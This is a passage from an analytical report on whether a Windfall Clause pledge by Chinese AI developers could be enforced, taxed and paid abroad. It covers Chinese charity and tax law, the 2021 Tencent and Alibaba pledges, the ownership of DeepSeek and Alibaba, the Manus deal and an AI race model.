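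Whether a charity can sue for a promised gift therefore depends partly on the gift's purpose. Suppose a developer in Hangzhou signs a private, written agreement to pay for medical research. Health is a charitable purpose in Chinese law, but it isn't on the short list of purposes for which a written agreement is enough, so the charity might be unable to sue. It could sue if the agreement were for poverty relief, or if the developer had announced the gift online or had the agreement notarized. A Windfall Clause is meant to serve whatever the world most needs decades from now, which may not be on that list, so its drafters should have the pledge both announced online and notarized.

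A notarised promise would have one advantage over an English one, because the recipient's basic right is to the gift itself rather than to the damages that worried Bridge. If the developer's owners moved the profits into another company they controlled to evade the debt, Article 23 of the Company Law could make that company liable as well. The owners could probably still avoid the debt by selling the technology to an unconnected buyer before the windfall.

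A written donation agreement must state the quantity of the gift and the date of delivery, and the donor must have the right to dispose of the property. A share of profits that may never exist fits these rules badly, and it is unclear under the Charity Law whether a formula such as the windfall function would satisfy them. If the charity failed to meet obligations in the contract, the developer would have a year to revoke the gift, so adding conditions would give the developer more grounds to revoke it.

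A donor can also stop paying if its finances have worsened so much that payment would seriously harm its business. This exception matters less for a Windfall Clause than for an ordinary pledge, because the clause requires little payment unless profits are enormous. But a developer might earn the profit in one year, lose most of it to a fine or a failed investment before the payment date, and then have a good claim to be excused from paying.

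The greater difficulty would be getting a court to enforce a pledge. Zhou Qiang, then president of the Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence in 2017 as a mistaken Western idea. A Chinese charity with a notarised agreement would have a decent case against a mid-sized company, but it would probably win against a developer whose profit was a noticeable share of world output only if the Party wanted it to.

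### Tax, and the rules for the charity

Chinese tax law is slightly more generous to corporate donors than American law. Under Article 9 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Enterprise Income Tax* (2018), a company can deduct gifts of up to 12% of its total annual profit, compared with 10% of taxable income in the United States. It can carry any excess forward for up to three years.

The illustrative windfall function passes the Chinese limit at a higher profit than the American one. If the profit is $x$% of GWP, the share owed reaches 12% when

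$$0.2 - \frac{0.191}{x} = 0.12, \qquad x = \frac{0.191}{0.08} \approx 2.39$$

That is a profit of about $3 trillion at the IMF's April estimate of GWP for 2026. Carrying the excess forward helps only if a less profitable year follows. Suppose a developer earns 3% of GWP in one year and 2% in each of the next two, and GWP stays at $126.3 trillion. In the first year it owes $517 billion but can deduct only $455 billion, so it carries $62 billion forward. In each of the later years it owes $264 billion and could deduct up to $303 billion, so it deducts $39 billion of the excess in the second year and the rest in the third. If its profit had stayed at 3% of GWP, it could not have deducted the excess in any later year.

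China's standard corporate income tax rate is 25%, but companies that the government recognises as high-technology enterprises pay 15%. On a $5 trillion profit, after deducting the $488 billion gift, the Chinese treasury would collect about $1.13 trillion at the standard rate or $677 billion at the lower one. The lower amount is less than the roughly $950 billion that the American Treasury would collect in the same case. The government designed the discount to help technology firms grow, and it would have little reason to keep it for a firm that already earned trillions.

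Tax deductions also favour Chinese recipients. The authorities publish a list of charities whose receipts donors can use to claim deductions, and a foreign distributor would not normally be on it. A gift to a listed charity falls under Chinese charity law, so the charity would need the developer's consent to change the purpose set in the donation agreement. This lets the developer keep some control long after it has paid.

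A foundation that also raises money from the public must normally spend at least 70% of the previous year's income (or of its three-year average) on charitable work. If such a foundation received $488 billion, it would have to spend about $342 billion the next year, unless it explained to the authorities why it could not. A charitable trust might suit a windfall better. The Charity Law allows the donor to appoint an independent supervisor, who can take the trustee to court for misusing the money.

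The 2023 amendments to the law also placed charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party, which the 2016 version didn't mention. The state gives special preference to charity that contributes to "significant national strategies", and officials can enter donations in a company's credit record. If a developer asked the authorities where to give its windfall, they would probably have many suggestions.

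### The pledges of 2021

The best evidence of how China's large technology companies give under political pressure comes from 2021, when Tencent and Alibaba together promised 200 billion yuan (about $31 billion) in less than five months.

| Company | Announced | Amount | Main purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 19 April | 50 billion yuan | Basic science, education, rural development, carbon neutrality |
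| Tencent | 18 August | 50 billion yuan | Incomes of the poor, basic health care, rural economy, schooling |
| Alibaba | 2 September | 100 billion yuan by 2025 | Small businesses, farming, insurance for gig workers, a fund of 20 billion yuan for common prosperity |

These sums were huge by China's standards. China Daily puts charitable donations nationwide at a little over 200 billion yuan, about what the two companies promised to spend over several years. Individuals give little. *China's revised charity law lacks incentives to spur donations*, in the South China Morning Post, cites a Peking University survey of more than 17,000 people in which fewer than half had donated in the past year and donors gave about 384 yuan ($54) each a year. China Daily says officials want charity to redistribute wealth, and for that they have to look to companies and the very rich.

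The pressure had begun after Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, criticised financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days, the regulators stopped what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history, that of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. In April 2021 the competition authority fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position, and nine days later Tencent announced its first programme.

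That summer the authorities also turned to Tencent. They blocked a merger of two video-game streaming companies that it had backed and made it give up exclusive music rights. A state newspaper compared online games to opium. On 17 August President Xi Jinping chaired a meeting on "common prosperity", his campaign to reduce inequality. The meeting called for more "third distribution", Chinese officials' term for gifts, as distinct from income that the market distributes and the state redistributes through taxes and benefits. Tencent doubled its pledge the next day, and Alibaba announced its own about two weeks later.

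Both companies managed the money themselves instead of handing it to an outside body. Tencent set up a division to run its programmes, and Alibaba put its chief executive, Daniel Zhang, in charge of a working group. They could therefore spend the money on things that were also good for business. Alibaba sells services to small merchants, so a subsidy that helps them grow may well bring it more fees. Tencent's accounts combine donations and its own expenses for the two programmes on a single line, so it is hard to tell how much it gave away.

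The companies were also much slower to spend the money than to promise it. In 2022 Tencent committed 10 billion yuan to support scientists doing basic research, one of the clearest gifts in either programme, but spread it over ten years. Hardly anything in the announcements was for people outside China. Alibaba's plan to help small businesses abroad was for Chinese businesses that wanted foreign customers.

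Probably nobody could have sued the companies if they had paid nothing. They made their promises in public, which is one of the conditions for a lawsuit under the Charity Law, but the donor must also have broken a donation agreement. A general promise to spend money on rural development doesn't specify a recipient or a delivery date.

### A gift or a levy

These events can be read as encouraging for anyone who wants a Chinese developer to share a windfall. Two companies promised sums that American firms seldom approach, and no shareholder lawsuit stopped them. Alibaba made a profit of about 150 billion yuan in the year to March 2021. Spread evenly to the end of 2025, its pledge came to roughly 15% of that profit each year, a larger share than the Windfall Clause would take from a profit of $5 trillion. Not all of the pledge was charity, since it included subsidies, but even half would have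 been large by the standards of corporate giving.

On the other reading, the state took the money and let the companies call it a gift. The timing of the pledges supports this view, as do their purposes, which closely resembled government policies. The companies also had reason to fear that refusing would bring another investigation.

The National People's Congress' *Public Welfare Donations Law of the People's Republic of China* (1999) requires donations to be voluntary and forbids compulsory quotas, even disguised ones. The Charity Law repeats the ban and provides for sanctions against officials who break it. The legislature was still forbidding forced donations 24 years after the 1999 law, so the practice has presumably not ended. But the ban would not have helped Tencent, because a speech by the president was enough to prompt its pledge, and no official is known to have named a sum.

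The government seems to have decided that the companies should give, and for what broad purposes, but let them choose the projects, the pace and to some extent whether the money was a gift at all. This wasn't quite a levy either, because a levy would have gone to the treasury and the companies could not have spent it on projects near their own line of business. The pressure eased when the economy weakened, and by February 2025 Xi was meeting Ma and other entrepreneurs to encourage private business.

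The pledges are a poor model for a Windfall Clause because the amounts depended on the politics of summer 2021 and no independent body had a right to collect them. They were also much smaller than a windfall of $488 billion a year, which is about 16 times what the two companies promised in total. For a sum of that size, the government would be more likely to use a tax, a special fund or a share in the company than to rely on voluntary pledges.

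Still, the episode suggests that getting a Chinese developer to give would be easier than getting it to give to foreigners. Its directors could probably agree within days once the government approved, and almost certainly wouldn't sign anything large if the government objected.

### Sending the money abroad

A gift to people in other countries would need more permissions than a gift at home, because China controls the exchange of yuan for foreign currency. Under a 2009 notice from the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, a company donating to a foreign non-profit must give its bank proof that the recipient is lawfully registered and a notarised agreement stating what the money is for. Notarisation also makes a gift hard to revoke, so a charity that had the agreement notarised to make the promise enforceable would already have the document the bank needs.

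The main obstacle to paying $488 billion abroad would be the size of the payment rather than the paperwork. In 2015 China's foreign reserves fell by a record $513 billion as the central bank sold dollars to support the yuan. Alarmed, the government tightened controls on money leaving the country and discouraged companies from buying foreign hotels, film studios and football clubs. A Windfall Clause could cause an outflow of almost the same size every year. A country with a developer that profitable would probably also have much larger export earnings, so the yuan might withstand the outflow, but the government, rather than the developer, would decide whether to allow the payment.

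A Chinese charity could collect the money at home and spend it abroad, and the Charity Law's list of charitable purposes isn't limited to helping people in China. But a charity that works with foreign organisations or individuals must first complete the required approvals and filings, which officials could delay indefinitely. Officials could also revoke the registration of a charity whose work they judged a danger to national security, and they might easily describe giving away money from a strategic technology as such a danger.

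A foreign distributor that went to mainland China to ask a developer to sign a Windfall Clause might be breaking the law. Since 2017 foreign non-governmental organisations have had to register with the police or work through a Chinese partner, and they may not raise funds on the mainland. The Charity Law's definition of fundraising includes approaches to specific potential donors, so asking even one developer could count. It would be safer for the developer to make the first approach, or for the two to meet outside the mainland.

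Goods have been easier to send abroad than money. In March 2020 the Jack Ma and Alibaba foundations gave African countries more than a million coronavirus tests and six million masks. The foundations could buy these in China with yuan, and the gift improved China's reputation, as the government wanted at the time. A developer could likewise give foreign hospitals or schools free use of its AI systems, which would require computing power but not dollars.

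The most promising source of cash would be profits that never entered China. Chinese companies may keep foreign earnings abroad under certain conditions, so a subsidiary in Singapore that sold AI services to the rest of the world could pay a distributor from its own account. The subsidiary would have to sign the promise itself and earn enough of the profit. The Chinese government could still pressure the parent company, whose managers and engineers live in China, but the money it was trying to block would already be outside Chinese banks.

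## Who owns the Chinese developers, and who can stop a sale

A Chinese developer's foreign subsidiary could pledge part of a windfall only if the people who control its parent company agreed, and anything it kept would belong to the parent's shareholders. Those shareholders vary widely by developer. One man owns about two-thirds of DeepSeek, while investors around the world own Alibaba.

| Developer | Where the parent is incorporated | Main owners | Listing | State's share |
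|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Mainland China | Its founder, about 67% | Shanghai, planned for 2027 | About 5% |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | Mainland China | Founders, technology companies, venture funds, the public | Hong Kong | Stakes held by several cities |
| Moonshot AI | Offshore | Founders, Alibaba, Tencent, venture funds | None yet | No large stake publicly known |
| Alibaba | Cayman Islands | The public, largely through investment funds | New York and Hong Kong | Special stakes in some subsidiaries |

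### One man's company

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until the summer of 2026. In April, 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek增資 創辦人梁文鋒持股從1％飆至34％* used China's company register to put founder Liang Wenfeng's stake at 84.29% and his share of the votes at 100%. DeepSeek then raised about 51 billion yuan in June, including about 20 billion from Liang, and about 105.5 billion yuan in the autumn. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reports that the second round valued the company at 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* estimates that Liang still owns 67.42%, including indirect holdings.

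Liang gave up even less control than that figure suggests. The 31 investors in the second round hold their stakes through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. A consulting firm manages the partnership and casts its votes. The firm's own stake in the partnership is 0.0001%, according to *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026), and Liang owns 99% of the firm. The first round worked in much the same way, and its investors had to agree not to sell for five years.

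The investors would therefore have a claim on DeepSeek's dividends but no way to make it pay any. Under Chinese law, shareholders vote on how to distribute profits, and Liang controls the vote. The Company Law gives minority shareholders some protection. If a company has made profits for five years in a row and paid nothing out, a shareholder who voted against this can ask the company to buy back their shares. But the shareholder here is the partnership, so Liang would have to make the request on its behalf, to a company he controls.

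If DeepSeek did pay out, Tencent would probably receive the most after Liang. Tencent put 10 billion yuan into each round, giving it about 4% of DeepSeek at the reported valuations, and the battery maker CATL has about 3%. Tencent's largest shareholder is Prosus, a Dutch company controlled by the South African group Naspers, so a very small part of the gains might reach South African pension savers.

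State-linked investors hold roughly 5% of DeepSeek. They provided about 27% of its second funding round but only 2% of the first, according to 金融界's *曝DeepSeek第二轮融资1055亿元* (2026). Their 27% share of the partnership's 17.3% stake comes to 4.7% of DeepSeek, and the national AI fund, which invested about $150 million in the first round, adds roughly a quarter of a percentage point. The estimate is rough because China Mobile, which is counted as state-linked, also has private shareholders, and some of the private funds may be managing state money.

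DeepSeek wants to list in Shanghai early in 2027, according to Mint's *Chinese AI startup DeekSeek raises $15 billion ahead of potential IPO*. A listing would let the public buy shares but wouldn't by itself end Liang's control.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai is a mainland company whose shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, so foreigners can own part of it directly. Its founders and their allies controlled about a third of the votes before the listing. Alibaba, Tencent and the food-delivery company Meituan had also invested by then. In 2025, companies owned by the cities of Hangzhou, Zhuhai, Chengdu and Shanghai announced investments of 300 million to 1 billion yuan each. A windfall at Z.ai would go to these groups and to anyone who had bought shares in Hong Kong.

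Much less is public about Moonshot, which isn't listed. City News Service's *DeepSeek Nears Massive 100 Billion Yuan Funding Round* gives its valuation as $35 billion after several funding rounds in 2026. The best evidence about its owners comes from Alibaba, which told its investors in 2024 that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot. Later rounds must have reduced that percentage, but a good part of any Moonshot dividend would still go to Alibaba, and through Alibaba to its foreign shareholders. Moonshot's investors hold shares in an offshore parent, the usual arrangement for a Chinese start-up with foreign backers.

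Tencent has invested in DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, and Alibaba has invested in Z.ai and Moonshot. If any of these developers earned a windfall, at least one of the two investors, both incorporated in the Cayman Islands, would probably receive part of it. If a campaigner could get only two companies in China to sign a pledge on windfall profits, Alibaba and Tencent might be good choices, although their pledges would cover only their own profits, not those of the companies they part-own.

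### Alibaba and the variable interest entity

Alibaba's public shareholders own a Cayman company that owns some of the Chinese business outright and controls the rest by contract. The arrangement works as follows:

1. Investors in New York and Hong Kong buy shares in the Cayman parent, Alibaba Group Holding.
2. The parent owns companies in Hong Kong and elsewhere, which in turn own subsidiaries in mainland China. Chinese law allows this for most kinds of business.
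3. Chinese law limits foreign ownership of some businesses, including many internet services. Separate Chinese companies hold the licences for these, and Chinese citizens connected with Alibaba own them on paper.
4. A mainland subsidiary controls each licence-holding company through contracts. It lends the paper owners the money for their shares. In return they pledge the shares to it, let it vote for them, and give it an option to buy the shares.
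5. The licence-holding company pays the subsidiary for services, and the fees can take up most of its profit. The subsidiary can then send the money to the Cayman parent as dividends.

Accountants call the licence-holding company a variable interest entity (VIE), and the term is now also used for the whole structure. Alibaba reports the VIEs' profits as its own under American accounting rules, so a reader of its accounts might not notice that Alibaba's shareholders don't own the VIEs.

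If a Chinese court or regulator refused to uphold the contracts, the shareholders would keep the subsidiaries but lose the VIEs. If Alibaba earned $85 billion in subsidiaries and $15 billion in VIEs, the $15 billion would be at risk, and so would some of the $85 billion, because it would depend on the VIEs' licences. For example, a subsidiary that sells software to an online marketplace would have little business if someone else took over the marketplace. Alibaba's annual reports say that its wholly owned subsidiaries hold most of the assets and earn most of the revenue, so its shareholders are safer than those of a company that keeps nearly everything in VIEs. Its AI business may be less safe, though, because China also restricts foreign ownership of cloud services, through which Alibaba sells its models.

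Alibaba's shareholders have already lost a company this way. In 2011 it emerged that Jack Ma had ended the contracts that gave Alibaba control of its payment business, Alipay, and moved it to a company he controlled. He said that the central bank would only license a payment company with Chinese owners. Yahoo and the Japanese investor SoftBank, which together owned most of Alibaba, complained that nobody had asked them. They settled for a share of Alipay's profits plus a payment of between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay was listed or sold. Alipay's parent, Ant Group, was worth more than $300 billion just before its cancelled listing in 2020. Alibaba had renegotiated by then and owned a third of Ant, but the original $6 billion cap shows how far a settlement can fall short when it is agreed before anyone knows what the company will be worth.

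China's supreme court has ruled both ways on contracts of this general kind. In 2012 it voided an agreement under which a mainland company held bank shares for a Hong Kong company that wasn't allowed to own them, and it awarded the Hong Kong company only part of the gain. In 2016 it refused to void the sale of a school to a company with a VIE structure. The Foreign Investment Law, in force since 2020, doesn't mention VIEs. The government has tolerated them for more than two decades, and so many large companies use them that banning them outright would hurt China as well. But it might stop tolerating them if AI produced a windfall, because the sums leaving the country would be much larger than anything a VIE has earned so far.

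As long as the contracts held, most of a windfall at Alibaba would go to its public shareholders, many of them foreign. Alibaba has paid a yearly dividend since 2023. Shareholders have limited control over the company because a partnership of senior managers has the right to nominate most of the directors.

### How the state takes part

Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, argue that the Chinese state usually takes part in AI companies as a minority shareholder. Their working paper, published by ECGI, a network of corporate governance researchers, covers 15 "AI National Champions". The science ministry named these companies between 2017 and 2019 to lead in fields such as speech recognition and self-driving cars. At the end of 2024, the state owned 6.17% of each company on average.

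The average overstates the usual stake, since the state owned nothing in ten of the 15 companies. Its 41.6% stake in the camera maker Hikvision accounts for much of the total, and without Hikvision the average falls to about 3.6%. The paper's text lists three companies with state equity but its table shows five, and the paper describes iFlytek and Ping An as state-controlled in one place and not in another. These problems do not undermine the main finding. More seriously, the table counts shares in only one company per group, usually the listed parent, so it misses stakes in subsidiaries, where the state has acquired some of its most useful rights.

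A "golden share" is a stake of about 1% that a state body buys in a company's subsidiary. It comes with special rights, often a board seat and a veto over matters such as investments and executive appointments. A fund controlled by China's internet regulator holds small stakes in subsidiaries of Alibaba and Tencent. A veto over who runs a subsidiary would matter much more to the state than 1% of the dividends.

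An ordinary minority stake can also come with influence. When the state-owned operator China Mobile bought about 15% of iFlytek, a speech-recognition company, it promised not to buy more without the controlling shareholders' consent. In exchange iFlytek set up a strategy committee that had to include a director of China Mobile's choosing. At the insurer Ping An, the Party secretary of a Shenzhen state holding company sits on a similar committee, and Ping An says that it adopted all of the committee members' suggestions in 2024. (It doesn't say how many of them the company had already planned to follow.)

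Local governments give subsidies, tax breaks and cheap land to companies that pursue national goals, and sometimes relax enforcement in new fields. Local governments are also customers, though Cheng and Lim argue that companies benefit less from this than outsiders assume. Contracts and regulations restrict what a company may do with government data. As a result, many firms develop their products with public, synthetic or in-house data instead.

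Other scholars think counting shares misses most of the state's power. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in 2014 that whether a company is state-owned or private matters much less in China than elsewhere, because both kinds depend on the government's favour. Cheng and Lim cite a finding that only five of the founders or controllers of China's 100 largest private companies had no formal ties to the party-state. The Company Law also requires companies to provide for the activities of Communist Party organisations within them.

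Formal ties are weak evidence of obedience, since a seat in a national advisory body also lets a founder lobby the government. DeepSeek's funding is better evidence, but it is mixed. The national AI fund considered leading the first round but ended up with a small part of it, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026) reports that at least one state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules forbade it to join such a partnership, and that investors who asked for better terms were unable to negotiate. A founder who merely took orders could hardly have treated state investors this way. But the national fund was the only outside investor to get voting rights in the first round (The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*). Its votes can't outweigh Liang's, but they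 give it a formal place at shareholders' meetings, which Tencent did not get for its investment.

Shareholdings determine who receives a windfall if the government leaves the money alone. The giving pledges of 2021 suggest that it might not, because they came from companies in which the state owned almost nothing. The state's shareholdings, 5% of DeepSeek and almost none of Alibaba, are therefore a poor guide to how much of a windfall it could obtain.

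### What China would collect in tax

Even if the government used no pressure, it would get far more from taxes than from its shares. The standard tax rate on profits is 25%, but high-technology enterprises pay 15%. To qualify, a large company must spend at least 3% of its sales on research and earn at least 60% of its income from high-technology products and services, which a leading AI developer would probably manage. "Key software enterprises" on a government list pay nothing in their first five profitable years and 10% afterwards. Alibaba's subsidiaries have used both of the lower rates. Most companies can also deduct their research spending twice from their taxable profit.

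A Chinese individual normally pays 20% tax on dividends, while a Chinese company usually pays none on dividends from another Chinese company. China withholds 10% from dividends to foreign companies, or 5% if the recipient is a genuine Hong Kong parent that owns at least a quarter of the company paying them.

The table applies these rates to DeepSeek, assuming that it earned $5 trillion, as in the earlier examples, gave nothing away and paid out everything left after tax.

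| Tax rate on profits | Tax on profits | Left for shareholders | Liang's 67.42% | His tax at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $1.25 trillion | $3.75 trillion | $2.53 trillion | $506 billion |
| 15% | $750 billion | $4.25 trillion | $2.87 trillion | $573 billion |
| 10% | $500 billion | $4.5 trillion | $3.03 trillion | $607 billion |
| 0% | $0 | $5 trillion | $3.37 trillion | $674 billion |

At the standard rate, the state would collect about $1.76 trillion from these two taxes and about $190 billion more from its 5% stake. In the last row, a company with the largest profit in history pays no tax on it, because the exemption starts in the first profitable year and has no upper limit.

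Liang could also postpone his own tax for as long as he liked, because he controls whether DeepSeek pays a dividend. A listing in Shanghai might reduce that tax. China exempts individuals from tax on dividends from listed shares they have held for more than a year. Under current rules, Liang could benefit for the shares he owns directly once the restrictions on selling them ended.

If Alibaba's mainland subsidiaries instead earned the $5 trillion and paid 15% tax, they would have $4.25 trillion left to send abroad, and China would withhold 10% of that, or $425 billion. The remaining $3.83 trillion would reach the parent company in the Cayman Islands, which tax neither profits nor dividends, and shareholders would then owe tax in their own countries. China could claim more if its tax authorities decided that managers really ran the Cayman parent from Hangzhou. They could then treat it as a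 Chinese resident and tax its worldwide income, even though it is incorporated elsewhere.

### Manus, a company that tried to leave

Meta's purchase of Manus is the best recent evidence on whether a firm can escape a state's claim by moving abroad. Manus makes an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as research and report-writing with little supervision. Its parent, Butterfly Effect, began in China in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched the agent in March 2025. That summer, after a funding round led by the American firm Benchmark, it became a Singapore company and laid off staff in China (*Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026)).

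Moving to Singapore was attractive because American rules restrict investment in Chinese AI companies, and a foreign buyer could own a Singapore company much more easily. Chinese officials called such moves "Singapore washing", according to IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal*.

Meta announced its purchase of the AI startup Manus on 29 December 2025. The companies never published the price, but press reports put it at $2 billion or somewhat more. Chinese regulators began examining the deal in January, and in March authorities stopped two of the founders from leaving the country (The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus*). On 27 April, after the deal had closed, the government prohibited it and ordered the parties to undo it.

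The order came from the office that reviews foreign investments for threats to national security. *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*, an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes the announcement as saying that the office acted "in accordance with laws and regulations", a phrase that gives no details. The 2020 rules for these reviews cover direct and indirect investment in China, including in important information technology, and let the office order a buyer to reverse a completed deal. The Foreign Investment Law makes the decision final, so Meta couldn't appeal to a Chinese court.

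Accounts of the reasoning differ. *Meta Thought It Had a $2 Billion Deal for AI Startup Manus* (Small, 2026) says the investigation concerned export controls and technology transfer rules. IBTimes UK goes further, claiming that Chinese law treats any technology developed by Chinese teams on Chinese soil as a domestic asset wherever the owner is registered. It cites no statute for this, and the claim conflicts with ordinary property law, under which a company can sell a patent to a foreigner. A narrower explanation is sufficient, that buying Manus's Singapore parent was an indirect investment in China if Manus still had staff, subsidiaries or technology there. Sources disagree about how much it still had in China. The Decoder says the core team had moved to Singapore, while IBTimes UK cites a *New York Times* report that the developers were still in Beijing and Wuhan.

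Many observers doubted that anyone could undo the deal, because Meta had already built Manus's technology into its own products. A person familiar with the government's thinking told the *Financial Times* that the order was mainly a warning to others and a bargaining chip for a coming summit with President Trump. The parties still complied, and by June Meta had cut Manus off from its data and systems (Lee, *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, 2026). The original investors, including Tencent, planned to buy the company back for $2 billion and considered turning it into a joint venture incorporated in China (The Business Times, *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta*, 2026). Manus declared itself independent again on 1 September. In October it raised more than $500 million from Boyu Capital, IDG Capital and several earlier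 backers (Exame, *Sob pressão de Pequim, IA Manus se separa da Meta*, 2026).

The order also changed who gained. Manus didn't publish its valuation in October, but earlier reports suggested about $4 billion. If that is right, and the investors paid $2 billion as planned, a gain of well over a billion dollars within months went to the founders and their mostly Chinese backers instead of Meta's shareholders.

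China had no direct power over a Singapore company's share register or Meta's headquarters in California, but it had leverage over two Manus founders, who couldn't leave the country. Meta also risked losing revenue from advertisers in China, which exceeded $18 billion in 2024, though nobody outside the company knows how much this mattered. Incorporating in Singapore changed the law that governed Manus's directors but left China with other ways to put pressure on the company. Duncan Clark, an early adviser to Alibaba, said the lesson for other founders was that "if you start in China, you stay in China". A firm whose founders, engineers and customers had all left China years earlier would be harder for China to pressure, but it would also have trouble starting there in the first place.

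The government has since tried to intervene earlier with such firms. IBTimes UK cites reports that the government now requires approval before Americans invest in leading AI companies, including Moonshot, StepFun and TikTok's parent ByteDance. It also cites reports that regulators want to restrict Hong Kong listings through offshore parents. If they do, Moonshot may have to move its parent to the mainland before it can list. Over time, foreigners would then be entitled to a smaller share of the dividends from a Chinese windfall, whatever happened to the VIE.

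A state that blocks sales has one advantage for a charity holding a Windfall Clause, which is that it removes many of the possible buyers for a signatory's technology. A signatory in Delaware could escape much of its obligation by selling its technology to an outsider before the windfall, but a Chinese signatory would find it hard to sell to any foreigner. It could still sell to another Chinese company, and the government might welcome that. When Manus needed a new owner in July, Tencent was negotiating for the biggest stake, according to Dina (2026), *Tencent in talks to become Manus' largest shareholder*.

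## A promise that only one country's firms sign

The Windfall Clause is voluntary, so one country's firms might sign it while their foreign rivals don't. American developers are more likely to sign, since O'Keefe and colleagues worked out the proposal mainly under American law. If all the leading American developers signed and no Chinese developer did, the clause would pay out only if an American firm earned the windfall.

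The table shows how much the promise would fail to collect under two invented sets of odds. Both assume that a firm earns the $5 trillion profit used in the earlier examples, on which a signatory would owe $488 billion a year.

| | China at 20% | China at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an American firm earns the windfall | 75% | 55% |
| Chance that a firm in a third country earns it | 5% | 5% |
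| Expected yearly payment if only American firms sign | $366 billion | $268 billion |
| Expected payment missed | $122 billion | $220 billion |
| Gain if every Chinese firm signs too | $98 billion | $195 billion |

If Chinese firms also signed, the expected payment would rise by 27% in the first case and 73% in the second. China's odds only double between the two cases, but the percentage increase nearly triples because the expected payment from American firms alone is lower in the second case.

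A signature is worth less if the firm may not pay. Assume, again for illustration, that an American signatory would pay with a probability of 60% and a Chinese one with a probability of 30%. With China at 20%, getting every Chinese firm to sign would add an expected $29 billion a year, while a better contract that raised the American probability to 70% would add $37 billion. With China at 40%, the Chinese signatures would add $59 billion and the better American contract only $27 billion. A campaigner who could pursue only one of these projects should therefore choose the American contract in the first case and the Chinese signatures in the second.

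The size of a Chinese windfall could matter more than its probability, because the windfall function claims very little of a firm's profits below 1% of GWP. If a Chinese developer earned $2.5 trillion instead of $5 trillion, perhaps because it charged lower prices, it would owe about $22 billion instead of $488 billion. With a 20% chance of that smaller windfall, the developer's signature would add less than $5 billion a year in expectation.

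### A race in which every firm signs

These sums treat the odds as fixed, but a promise to share profits might change how firms compete. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies this by adding the clause to a 2016 model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

In the model, each firm has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum $\mu$, which measures how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. Each firm then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a firm down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every firm with nothing.

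When there is no disaster, a firm gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and $1 - e$ if a rival wins. The number $e$, called enmity, measures how bad a rival's victory is for the firm compared with a disaster. At $e = 0$ the firm doesn't care who wins, and at $e = 1$ it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

When the firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$, the leader chooses a safety level of $\Delta / e$, or 1 if that is smaller. If the leader took more precautions, the second firm would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking the leader. A narrow lead or strong enmity therefore makes the race dangerous.

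The clause adds two numbers. The pledged share $\tau$ is the part of the prize that the winner gives away, and the donation enmity $e_{wc}$ measures how bad the firms consider those gifts compared with a disaster. If every firm has signed, the race proceeds as if enmity had been multiplied by

$$\lambda_e = \frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau e_{wc}}$$

If two firms have an enmity of 0.5 and the leader is 0.2 ahead, the leader's safety without a clause is 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%. If both firms pledge half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the multiplier is 0.56 and the leader's safety rises to 72%. Giving half away makes the prize worth 10% less to the leader, but its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.65 because it is much more likely to survive to receive the prize.

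Firms can also decide whether to pledge before they know who is ahead. With a maximum capability of 2 and the same enmity, an unregulated race between two firms ends safely 77% of the time, and each firm expects a payoff of 0.58. If both pledge the whole prize, neither has a reason to skimp on safety, and each gets $1 - e_{wc}$ for certain, where $e_{wc}$ is the donation enmity. Both gain from pledging if $e_{wc}$ is below about 0.42. Firms in this model can benefit from giving away everything they win, provided they like the recipients at least a little more than they like a rival's victory.

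The paper finds that firms have more reason to join when more competitors, stronger enmity or a lower maximum capability make the race more dangerous. It also finds that firms that signed early would rarely want to withdraw once they learned who was ahead. The exception is a leader so far ahead that it would take full precautions anyway, because the clause would cost it money without making it safer. American firms with a comfortable lead over China might be in that position, at least if they ignored the competition among themselves.

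### Why the result doesn't cross the border

In the model, no firm owes anything unless every competitor has signed. This gives each firm a reason to join, because its signature may be the one that brings the clause into force. But it also means that a promise signed only by American firms would have no effect.

Under the same payoffs, if only the leader makes an unconditional promise, how safe it can be depends on how much the second firm would mind losing. If the leader gives half the prize to causes with a donation enmity of 0.2, the second firm's average enmity is halfway between 0.5 and 0.2, or 0.35, and the leader can maintain a safety of 0.2 / 0.35, or 57%.

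| Who has signed | Leader's safety | Leader's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 40% | 0.40 |
| Both firms | 72% | 0.65 |
| Only the leader, and the rival likes its causes | 57% | 0.51 |
| Only the leader, and the rival doesn't expect it to pay | 40% | 0.36 |

An American firm could therefore gain from signing alone, but only if its Chinese rival believed the promise and saw some good in the gifts. If the rival disliked the gifts as much as it disliked losing, the result would be the same as in the last row, and the leader would give away part of its prize without improving safety.

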